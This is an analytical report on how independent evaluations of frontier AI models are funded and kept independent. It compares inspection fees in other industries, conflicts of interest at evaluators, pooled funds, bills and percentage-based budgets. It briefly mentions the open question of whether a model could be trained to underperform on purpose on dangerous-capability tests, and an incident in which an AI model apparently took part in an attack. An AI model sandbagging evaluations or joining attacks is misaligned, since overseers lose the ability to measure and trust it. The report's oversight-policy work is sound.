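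*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests matching the depth of an evaluation to how much the model has changed. For a minor update, evaluators might only need to query the model. A significant jump in capability would call for limited access to its internals, and a step change would call for full access, including permission to retrain it. This would direct the most effort to the models evaluators know least about, so a model that was cheap to develop could receive more scrutiny than an expensive one.

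### Staff

Even with more money, it takes time to increase the number of qualified evaluators, and the few private groups in the field often focus on particular risks, as Brundage and colleagues note. If funding doubled next month, evaluation groups would compete for much the same people, and part of the money would probably go to higher pay or to moving staff between groups.

The kind of funding matters too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve African AI projects, all of which relied on time-limited grants, credits from technology providers or similar support. Some produced high-quality evaluations, but the ability to evaluate ended with the money unless something outlasted the project. The paper recommends multi-year funding and dedicated compute because following a model through its updates and building expertise both take years. By the same reasoning, $10 million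 a year for five years could support more evaluation than $50 million that an evaluator had to spend in one year.

### Time before release

Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Charnock and colleagues note. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. But a longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

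That delay can cost more than the evaluation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $627 million a week. If a new model would have raised it by 5 per cent, a week's wait would postpone $31 million of revenue, more than twice the high budget for one model. In the $10 billion example, the extra week would have to raise the chance of finding the flaw by about 63 percentage points to be worth that much. With a loss of $100 billion, six points would be enough. (Lost revenue overstates the cost, since a developer also saves the expense of serving those customers.)

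Evaluators can avoid much of this cost by starting during training, as embedded teams can, when their work need not delay anything.

### Access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved or directly examine OpenAI's infrastructure data. A larger token budget would not have removed either restriction.

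Charnock and colleagues list three reasons for developers to limit access: trade secrets could leak, a model without safeguards could be misused, and supervision takes staff time. Developers can reduce some of these problems by spending money, for example on secure rooms, temporary accounts and a member of staff who coordinates the evaluation. There are also technical tools that let an evaluator examine a model without seeing its secrets, but Charnock and colleagues think they probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

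Other restrictions come from the developer's control over the arrangement. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He partly attributed short deadlines, limited connections and expensive tests to this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the developer sets the terms whether or not it pays for the work. A larger budget would not change that unless it came with access.

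### Weak evaluation science

Evaluators don't always know what a result means. Open Philanthropy listed basic questions researchers had yet to answer, such as how far better tools and prompts can raise a model's score, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether a developer could secretly train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Research can answer some of these questions and could make later evaluations cheaper. If a $10,000 test reliably predicted the result of a $1 million one, evaluators could save the expensive test for models that came close to a threshold. But Open Philanthropy expected its grants, typically between $200,000 and $5 million, to run for six months to two years. A developer may release several models in that time, and evaluators will have to judge them with existing methods.

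## How are inspection fees set in other industries, and who pays AI evaluators?

Companies pay for their financial audits, nuclear plant operators pay for their safety inspections, and drug makers pay for much of the review of their medicines. An AI developer that pays its evaluator is therefore following common practice. Industries differ in who sets the price, who chooses the inspector and who covers the difference when the work costs more than expected.

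### Financial audits

A company whose shares trade in America hires an accounting firm to audit its accounts, and the two negotiate a price. In 1980 the accounting researcher Dan Simunic set out what became the standard model of that price:

audit fee = hours of work × cost per hour + expected losses from lawsuits

Large companies take more hours to audit, as do companies with many subsidiaries or foreign operations. Risk raises both parts of the formula because auditors check a shaky company more carefully and investors may sue them if it fails.

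Researchers who compare fees across companies often fit a curve like this one:

audit fee = k × (company size)ᵇ

Here *k* reflects complexity and risk, and *b* is usually well below 1, often around 0.5. When *b* is 0.5, a company 100 times as large pays ten times as much. If a company with $1 billion of assets paid $1 million, or 0.1 per cent, a similar one with $100 billion would pay $10 million, or 0.01 per cent. At a fixed rate of 0.1 per cent, the larger company would pay $100 million.

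Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put the average fee for the large American companies in the S&P 500 index in the range of $10 million to $50 million a year.

When an audit takes longer than planned, the audit firm can ask for more money, accept a smaller profit or cut the work short. Investors can't easily tell if it has cut the work short. The company being audited can also replace an auditor it finds too expensive or too strict. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, but the company still pays.

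### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges plants by the hour for work it does for them individually, such as inspections and licence reviews. An annual fee covers most of its other costs.

hourly rate = cost of staff and their support ÷ hours of direct work

annual fee = (budget for one type of licensee − expected hourly charges) ÷ number of licensees

The NRC's fee rule for fiscal year 2025 set an hourly rate of $318 and an annual fee of roughly $5 million for each operating reactor. An inspector who spent 1,500 hours at one plant would cost the plant $477,000 in hourly fees. At that price, the six METR employees working at Anthropic would cost about $2.9 million a year, compared with $1.8 million at the rate assumed in the budgets for one model. The NRC's rate includes substantial overhead, which an evaluator with its own lawyers, offices and secure computers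 would also have to cover.

Operators of nuclear plants that need more inspection pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the extra hours. All reactor operators share any increase in the NRC's general costs, and when a reactor closes, the operators of the remaining reactors pay more. A 2019 law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities. The law also caps the annual fee for a reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation, but the NRC can waive the cap if keeping it would compromise safety.

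Some NRC inspectors work permanently at a plant. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, says the idea of embedded AI evaluators borrows from these resident inspectors, but the two are hired differently. The plant pays for a resident inspector's time, but the government employs the inspector and decides where to send them, so the plant can't choose a lenient inspector or decline to renew a strict one's contract.

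### New medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies under a law that Congress renews every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate how much money the fees should raise and how quickly the FDA should review applications. The FDA then adjusts the target each year for inflation, workload and its cash reserves, and divides it between two fees:

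application fee = 20% of target revenue ÷ expected number of full applications

yearly product fee = 80% of target revenue ÷ number of products that owe it

In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million for a drug application that included clinical data and about $442,000 a year for an approved product. The application fee depends on how many applications the agency receives. As an illustration, if application fees had to raise $300 million of a $1.5 billion target, the fee would be $4.7 million with 64 applications and $6 million with 50. A company pays the same fee whether its application is easy or difficult to review, and whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

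The yearly adjustments cover ordinary cost increases, but a large new task may have to wait for the next negotiation. The current five-year agreement runs until September 2027. Five years is a long time in AI, where Anthropic's research compute grew fivefold in a single year. The industry also helps negotiate both the FDA's income and its deadlines, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

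### Large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for their supervision. Under Article 43, the European Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the companies, mainly by number of users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

fee = the smaller of (Commission's costs × company's share of users) and (0.05% × net income)

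The Commission set out to collect about €45 million in the first year. If the cap reduces one company's fee, the others make up the difference until they reach their own caps. The example below divides costs of €40 million among three imaginary platforms.

| Platform | EU users | Share of costs | Net income | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | €10 million | €100 billion | €50 million | €30 million |
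| B | 100 million | €10 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €10 million |
| C | 200 million | €20 million | Loss | €0 | €0 |

Platform C has half the users and pays nothing because it made a loss. If the Commission's costs doubled to €80 million, A would reach its cap of €50 million and B would still pay €10 million. The Commission would have to find the other €20 million elsewhere.

Meta complained about this effect, and both Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The law required a general legal act, which the European Parliament and member governments could block. The court left the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so the Commission could correct the procedure. It did not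 strike down the fee itself or the cap.

A similar cap would work badly for AI developers. If a developer reported a full-year loss like Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026, it would owe nothing for its supervision the following year, however much cash it held.

### Direct payment by developers

AI evaluation has no established funding system like those for inspections in other industries. Evaluators are funded by contracts, donations and government money, and they also receive free use of the models they test.

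Accenture's work at Anthropic is the most prominent direct contract between an AI developer and an evaluator. Anthropic says it is paying for the work because of its "importance and urgency", The Straits Times reports, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. It had proposed such funding in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

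Accenture has other business with Anthropic, as it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a developer's largest deployment of a major product very likely qualifies.

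The comparison with Enron's auditor is only partly fair. Arthur Andersen sold consulting to Enron and stood to lose those fees if it upset its client. In the Claude Code arrangement, Accenture is Anthropic's customer, so Anthropic also has a reason to keep Accenture happy. But a firm that has built much of its work around Claude still has something to lose if its evaluators find Claude unsafe.

The letter allows developers to pay evaluators, but it rules out any payment that depends on the findings and asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The second condition is much harder to meet. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year under a contract that never mentions results. The developer can still decline to renew it, and an evaluator that gets most of its income from the contract will know this while writing its report. A longer contract that the developer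 could not easily cancel would help, as would a limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company.

### Free tokens

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on developers for access to the models it tests. Its founder, elizabethbarnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers provide free access for evaluations, and that several also provide it for research when no evaluation is under way.

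For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI gave METR's investigators $400,000 of free tokens to use a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). This arrangement is awkward because a fault shared by both models could have affected the analysis as well as the attack.

METR could probably have afforded the tokens, which would have cost less than 1 per cent of the $71 million donors had recently committed. But evaluators also need a developer's permission to use an unreleased model or read the developer's internal records. Charging evaluators full price for tokens would make the accounts look cleaner, but a developer could still shut out an evaluator it disliked.

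Even an unpaid evaluator may soften a report because it hopes to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, offers no solution to this problem. The Forum asks for protection against retaliation in its open letter, but a developer that gives access voluntarily can usually find another reason to withdraw it.

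### Donations

METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Some of its money comes from governments. Britain's AISI is also a listed donor, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

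Philanthropic money has its own ties to the industry. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman makes a broader argument about the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up or support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, who previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

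He asks how people would react if environmental groups evaluated BP and Shell with funding from the companies' investors. He expects some to reply that the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point because outsiders will judge the structure as a whole and may reasonably distrust it.

The financial site Protos reported a more specific allegation, which it had not verified, in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The blogger Kevin Bass claims that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds a stake in Anthropic. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander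 Berger, head of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

METR's published list includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the Moskovitz foundation mentioned in the allegation. But the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from many donors, so it doesn't show where all of METR's money originally came from.

METR's main defence is that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. METR's *Why donate?* says that a wide range of independent donors keeps the organisation's work trustworthy. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. These rules deal well with direct payment, but the ban on employee donations, as METR states it, doesn't mention outside investors,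 who concern Bak-Coleman most.

Neither Bak-Coleman nor Protos gives evidence that a donor changed a finding. It would also be hard to predict the direction of any bias, because a donor with shares in a developer might welcome a reassuring report, while one who fears AI might welcome an alarming one. But the test in METR's own policy is stricter than proof of influence. It is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and some reasonable outsiders evidently do trust it less.

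Donations have one advantage over a contract with the developer. An evaluator with 20 donors can lose one after an unpopular report and keep operating. But donors' priorities change, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too small and unpredictable to support the whole field.

### Jobs and competitors

After Bak-Coleman published his first post, people involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and wrote his second post about its gaps.

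The standard includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The question does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or current job offers. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its share sale was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but could still answer "No" to the question. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

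A four-year rule would be costly in a field this small, where many qualified people have worked for a developer and could return to one for higher pay. To protect its independence, an evaluator could require staff to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, but it would probably have to budget for higher salaries in return.

AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, which will help monitor OpenAI's training, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire from the work. American heart specialists' rules for writing clinical guidelines are stricter about competitors. An expert with ties to the maker of a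 competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

A pooled fund would collect money from several developers and choose the evaluators itself. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent nonprofit with initial funding from the Frontier Model Forum. Philanthropists could add to the developers' contributions. The fund would set minimum standards for evaluators, approve their methods, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

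Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each developer could contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They assume that leading companies' capital spending in 2025 was $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The percentage matches the EU's fee cap for online platforms but applies to a different base, and the proposal doesn't list work that would cost this much. It does compare the amounts with audit fees, which at least shows that large companies routinely pay such sums to be checked.

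With $10 million, the smallest contribution, the fund could pay for about four evaluations at the middle budget of $2.4 million, but not for one at the high budget of $14 million. With $50 million, it could pay for about 21 at the middle budget.

Capital spending is a poor base for charging a company that rents its chips. The cloud provider buys the data centre and records the capital spending, while the developer records a bill for computing. A fund that wanted a contribution from Anthropic might have to base it on the company's compute costs instead.

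| Possible base | Amount | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, lowest figure in the proposal | $19 billion | $9.5 million |
| Capital spending, highest figure in the proposal | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Anthropic's compute costs, 2025 | $7.33 billion | $3.7 million |
| Anthropic's compute costs, first half of 2026, doubled to make a year | $17.9 billion | $9 million |
| Yearly average of Anthropic's five largest compute contracts, once fully delivered | $103 billion | $52 million |

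Even the last sum is about a quarter of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity. The fund's advantage would be that it, rather than the developer, controlled the money, so a developer that disliked a report could not dismiss the evaluator without leaving the fund. But membership would be voluntary, and if a developer left, the other members would have to pay more or accept fewer evaluations.

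Under the proposal, industry could also help run the fund and set its standards, which would give the companies some influence over it. The Human Genome Project's ethics working group had a similar weakness because it depended on the project's funders for its budget.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would no longer choose who examined them, just as a nuclear plant doesn't choose its resident inspector. But the fee would be opt-in, so the developers that most need an audit might be the least likely to pay.

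The Federation wants private auditors to do the work partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own experts. Limited independence is also a problem for evaluators funded directly by governments, such as AISI and CAISI. They don't depend on developers for money, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly can cut their budgets or change their instructions.

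### Funding rules in laws and bills

Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires independent assessment in some circumstances. Signatories also promise independent evaluators "adequate free access" to their riskiest models after release. This covers the cost of tokens, but the code sets no budget for evaluators' staff and does not specify who should pay them.

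California's legislature passed SB 813 at the end of August 2026. According to Stan, it requires a state agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models. Certification determines who may do the testing, but a conflict of interest remains if the developer chooses and pays the certified organisation.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, has the most detailed funding terms. It would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. It would require outside checks only for two groups of larger developers, defined by their revenue and AI development spending over three years.

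| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance with its own safety framework | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |
| Who hires the checker | The developer | The developer |
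| Required amount | None | None |

The bill allows the developer to pay the auditor for the yearly audit, but no payment may depend on the results. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. This would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic if Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, but not from auditing OpenAI. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's use of Claude Code would count.

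A very large developer must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months, or more often if it chooses. These organisations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding and revenue. This disclosure could address some of Bak-Coleman's concerns about donors, depending on how far back the rules required an organisation to trace its grants.

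The only oversight fee the bill requires the government to collect from developers covers the cost of running a register of large developers. Developers would still buy evaluations privately, as companies buy financial audits, so they could look for the cheapest licensed organisation. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if its methods were inadequate, and could order an extra assessment after an incident, presumably at the developer's expense.

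The bill would also remove much of the liability cost that auditors build into their fees. Nobody could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. This should make verification cheaper and attract more organisations to a small field. But it would also remove one of an auditor's main financial reasons to be careful, leaving mostly the threat of losing its licence.

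Developers would have a strong reason to pay for the assessment, because the bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At that maximum, a single violation lasting two weeks would cost a developer about as much as the high budget for evaluating one model.

The bill sets no percentage, but it defines a usable base for a fee. "AI-related development expenditures" include spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company records the cost at once or spreads it over several years. A developer therefore could not shrink the base by recording costs later. The definition would not settle how to divide the cost of shared chips between research and serving customers. Because security and evaluation are included, a fee on this base would rise when a developer spent more on either.

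The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits and verification of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as Illinois' SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If the bill passed, a state that wanted developers to pay evaluators through a common fund would probably have to persuade Congress to create one.

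## Is a fixed percentage defensible?

A fixed percentage is easier to defend as a temporary minimum than as a permanent rule for the whole evaluation budget. It can get money to evaluators soon, and outsiders can check whether a developer has paid. But the amount may have little to do with how much testing a model needs.

In early December 2026, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House announced dates but no sum, so each company will have to decide for itself how much to spend on an audit.

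### The case for a fixed share

A fixed percentage is simple to state and to check. Trump's AI safety accord is neither, according to a former official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official worked for the committee that reviews foreign investments in America for security risks, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord records only what its signatories "believe" each company "should" do, which nobody can prove false. A promise to pay outside evaluators 1 per cent of the previous year's development spend by 31 March would be verifiable, and a penalty would make it enforceable. Its effectiveness would still depend on how the evaluators used the money.

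A simple rule also leaves less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for minimum compute shares, which apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government can't use them to punish one it dislikes. A company could bribe officials to overlook a breach, but that would be easier to prove than bias in a judgement about risk. Officials could show the same favouritism if they set each company's evaluation budget individually.

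Fixing the share in advance makes it harder to cut just before a release. Without a rule, the managers who want to launch a model may also decide how much testing to buy. The protection is weaker if the developer still controls the money, as OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly found when managers refused its requests for chips. Paying the year's money into a separate account in January would help, but it would not protect the time available for testing, which is probably under more pressure. A week's delay can postpone far more revenue than an evaluation costs, so a manager would gain much more by shortening the tests than by cutting their funding.

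A budget set as a share of development spend also grows with the industry without a new negotiation each year, unlike the dollar sum that Anthropic expects to invest. However, the budget may not need to keep pace, since evaluation costs may grow more slowly than development costs.

A fixed percentage would let evaluators plan further ahead. A group that negotiates a contract for each model can't promise a biologist two years of work. If a developer spent $2 billion a year on development and had to pay 1 per cent, evaluators could expect about $20 million a year. Half of that would employ 33 people at $300,000 each. Development spend can fall, but basing the payment on a three-year average would smooth out the changes.

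The best argument for a fixed share is that funding can start before anyone knows the right sum. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that the main requirements of a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take several years to build. A cost-based budget has a similar difficulty, because nobody can accurately price a test before it is designed, whereas money from a fixed share could pay for the design work.

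Gan's model of safety research gives this argument some support. Choosing a constant share early caused a loss only when safety work also advanced capabilities. Knowing about that side effect beforehand would have removed the whole loss, but knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. So in the model, a regulator can set a share without knowing how well the money will work, but needs to know whether it will also speed up AI development. Evaluation probably carries less of that risk than safety research, although developers can learn from difficult tests how to improve their models.

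### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call any percentage arbitrary, including the shares set for the genome project's ethics programme and for aid evaluation. A budget built from costs also involves a lot of judgement. The high budget for one model was 45 times the low one, largely because of choices about how much to test. An arbitrary percentage does less harm if the rule sets a date by which someone has to replace it.

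A more serious objection is that a fixed percentage ties the evaluation budget to a model's cost instead of its danger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI systems help to produce. The number of audits needed to be nearly sure of finding a failure depends on how common failures are, not on how much the developer spends. If a quarter of the contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99). If only 5 per cent would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

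A flat share would therefore reduce the testing of a dangerous model if the developer found a cheaper way to train it. A minimum in dollars would prevent the worst cases. Cost still matters somewhat, because larger companies have more to inspect. If auditors wanted the same 99 per cent chance in each of ten departments, they would need 170 audits instead of 17.

In its 2026 plan *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but still uses compute and spending to decide which developers the rules should cover. The thresholds are 10²⁶ operations for a model and $100 million of training spending in a year. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capability. A fixed share of development spend could likewise serve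 as a provisional way to set evaluation budgets.

Spending targets also encourage waste. An evaluator with money left at the end of the budget year might buy whatever it can use fastest, probably tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested frontier models on seven difficult benchmarks to measure the effect of larger token allowances. Raising allowances above typical levels improved performance significantly in advanced mathematics, hacking and a broad test of expert knowledge, but much less on medical questions and two sets of programming tasks. Tokens bought to use up a budget could therefore reveal a hidden ability or add little information, depending on the test.

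Letting evaluators carry unspent money into a reserve for incidents would remove the year-end rush to spend it, and publishing a list of what they bought would expose some of the remaining waste. But a developer could still treat the minimum as its full obligation. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and a company that only wants to reach 1 per cent has little reason to prevent this.

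Relabelling is a problem for any rule that rewards one category of spending. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute goes to safety, but Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for one week. A developer could also count technical help as evaluation, or value donated tokens at an inflated price.

Independent evaluation should be easier to count than safety research, because the company pays another organisation and an auditor can compare their accounts. Counting only cash towards the share, and recording tokens and staff time separately, would remove the most disputable items. The auditor would still need to decide which recipients were independent. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues recommend could provide a list.

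Finally, the money can grow faster than the number of evaluators. For a single developer spending $40 billion a year, one per cent is $400 million. Half of that would pay for 667 full-time evaluators at $300,000 each. METR has six people working at Anthropic. ARI says that no healthy market in private verification exists and that one may never emerge.

Evaluation requirements have little effect without enough people to carry them out. Under OpenAI's proposed framework, CAISI would evaluate models before release, but a developer could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. A large evaluation fund with too few evaluators would be limited in much the same way.

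Phasing in the share would reduce this problem. ARI wants government examiners to do all the work at first, with private verifiers joining only in fields where a regulator has certified that enough of them are accredited. The required share could start at 0.25 per cent and rise as the regulator certifies more capacity. In the meantime, some of the money could pay for training evaluators.

### Three developers that need the same testing

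The next table compares three rules for imaginary developers that spend $200 million, $2 billion and $40 billion a year on development. Their models are about equally dangerous, and each developer needs $20 million of testing a year. That would pay for one evaluation at the high budget of $14 million and two at the middle budget, with a little left over.

The flat rule sets the evaluation budget at 1 per cent of development spend. The mixed rule sets it at $10 million plus 0.5 per cent of development spend, capped at $100 million. The cost-based budget is the estimated cost of the work plus a 20 per cent reserve.

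| | $200 million developer | $2 billion developer | $40 billion developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing needed | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Flat 1% | $2 million | $20 million | $400 million | $422 million |
| $10 million plus 0.5%, at most $100 million | $11 million | $20 million | $100 million | $131 million |
| Cost plus 20% | $24 million | $24 million | $24 million | $72 million |

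The flat rule raises seven times the money needed but leaves the smallest developer with a tenth of what it needs. The smallest developer's $2 million would not cover the middle budget for one model. The largest developer pays $380 million too much, but that is less than 1 per cent of its development spend. If the models are equally dangerous, the untested cheap one is the bigger problem. Raising the rate to 10 per cent would close the smallest developer's shortfall, but the largest developer would then pay $4 billion a year.

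The flat rule also makes evaluators dependent on one company, since about 95 per cent of the money comes from the largest developer. ARI wants to cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. Few verifiers could grow large under that cap if almost all the money came from one developer.

Under the mixed rule, the smallest developer gets just over half of what it needs, and the cap limits the largest developer's overpayment to $80 million. The flat and mixed rules both give the middle developer exactly what it needs, with no reserve, but only because of the numbers in the example.

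The cost-based budget covers every developer for the least money. However, it takes 12 per cent of the smallest developer's spending, compared with 5.5 per cent under the mixed rule and 1 per cent under the flat one. Khan describes the cost of audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. Companies that can't afford that cost may stay out, which would leave the field to the largest developers.

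The cost-based budget also looks good because the table assumes the estimate is right. If planners listed only half the necessary work, they would estimate $10 million and set aside $12 million, leaving each developer $8 million short. The mixed rule would then do better for the two larger developers and almost as well for the smallest. Errors of this size do happen. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six.

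### If larger developers need more testing

Some evidence suggests that better models cost more to test. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involved translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The runs cost $125,606, and 62 per cent of that went on unsuccessful runs. The 125 hardest tasks, each solved by at most one model, accounted for 52 per cent of the total. They cost about $525 each across all nine models, compared with $277 for the others. Evaluators who replace solved tasks with harder ones should therefore expect their costs to rise.

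Newer models don't reliably make up for this by working more efficiently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that, at larger token allowances, they improved on older models mainly by solving more tasks and succeeding more consistently, and did not consistently need fewer tokens. But both papers are about capability, and a model that is cheap to develop can be very capable, so they support a link between testing costs and development spend only to the extent that spending produces capability.

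The form of that link can be written like the curve for audit fees:

testing needed = $20 million × (development spend ÷ $2 billion)ᵇ

If *b* is 0, every developer needs $20 million, as in the first comparison. If *b* is 1, the need rises in proportion to spending. If *b* is 0.5, a common value for audit fees, the need rises more slowly than spending.

| | $200 million developer | $2 billion developer | $40 billion developer |
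|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1% | $2 million | $20 million | $400 million |
| $10 million plus 0.5%, at most $100 million | $11 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| **Testing needed if *b* is 0.5** | **$6.3 million** | **$20 million** | **$89 million** |
| Cost plus 20% | $7.6 million | $24 million | $107 million |
| **Testing needed if *b* is 1** | **$2 million** | **$20 million** | **$400 million** |
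| Cost plus 20% | $2.4 million | $24 million | $480 million |

With *b* at 0.5, the mixed rule covers all three developers at a total of $131 million. The cost-based budget comes to $139 million because it adds a reserve for everyone. The flat rule still gives the smallest developer less than a third of what it needs and charges the largest more than four times too much.

The mixed rule also works for developers of other sizes. Let *u* be the square root of (development spend ÷ $2 billion). In millions of dollars, the rule provides 10 + 10*u*² before the cap, and the testing needed is 20*u*. The difference, 10(1 − *u*)², is never negative. The $100 million cap applies from $18 billion of spending but is enough up to $50 billion. The fit is exact only because of the numbers chosen. More generally, a fixed amount plus a small percentage can approximate a need that grows more slowly than spending.

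If *b* is 1, the flat rule funds exactly the testing each developer needs, with no reserve. The mixed rule's main fault is then its cap, which leaves the largest developer $300 million short. Under the same rule, the smallest developer pays over five times what its testing costs.

Only the last case supports a flat percentage as a permanent rule. The cost-based budget adjusts to all three cases if the estimates are accurate. Most of the uncertainty concerns the largest developer, whose need ranges from $20 million to $400 million depending on *b*. Nobody has published the cost records needed to determine which value of *b* is right.

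### A temporary minimum

A percentage could set a minimum budget for a limited period, rather than the whole budget. Each developer would have to pay at least 0.5 per cent of its development spend, for example, and evaluators could make a case for more by estimating what the work would cost. When the period ended, a budget based on recorded costs would replace the percentage.

ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In the later years, officials would review its functions at staggered times, and Congress's audit office would examine each one before the plan expired. Nine years would be too long to keep a fixed percentage, because the payment would grow 512-fold if development spend doubled every year. A three-year limit would hold that growth to eightfold and still give evaluators time to hire people and record their costs.

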